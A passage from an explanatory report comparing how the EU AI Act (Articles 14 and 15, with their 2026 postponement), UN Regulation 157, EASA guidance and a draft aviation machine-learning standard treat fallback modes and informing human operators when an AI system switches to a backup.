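The European Union's AI Act covers fallbacks and operators' awareness in separate articles. Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not explicitly require a backup. *Recital 75*, on the same site, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when something is wrong. Neither passage requires the system to notify anyone of the interruption.

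Article 14 comes closer, because it requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, override it and stop it safely. They would probably need some indication to detect a switch to a backup, but the article does not specify a notice, its content or its timing. UN Regulation 157 is much more precise and sets deadlines for warning the driver. Mavridou and colleagues note that NASA's human-system standard has separate types of requirement for showing the automation's status and for announcing a change of mode.

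| Rule | Fallback | Informing the operator | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience, possibly through a backup | No notice of a change of mode | Does not yet apply |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A way to stop the system safely | The operator must be able to detect malfunctions | Does not yet apply |
| UN Regulation 157 | A stop if the driver does not respond | Warnings within set times | Applies |

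*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The hospital could therefore keep using an old system that neither article covers.

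Cars, trains and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Articles 14 and 15 mostly apply to them indirectly. For instance, new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements "into account". The 2026 regulation moved machinery (which would include the warehouse truck) to a similar arrangement, and machinery's own AI requirements are due by August 2028. The regulation also clarified that a tool meant only to assist users or improve efficiency is not a safety component. A conflict alert would count as a safety component, but an AI route planner might not, even if losing it left controllers with more work than they could handle.

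The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says a workable human role includes training, alerting, override and recovery, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic when operations are abnormal. EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2026) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA still listed them as a proposal in September 2026.

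EASA also released a new version of its AI guidance for consultation in June 2026, which it says extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. In such operations, designers have to decide who, if anyone, should receive notice of a mode change.

The joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by its European counterpart EUROCAE, is not finished either. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The standard covers how to develop a learned system and show that it is safe. The group is assessing human factors in a separate draft report with the same target date.
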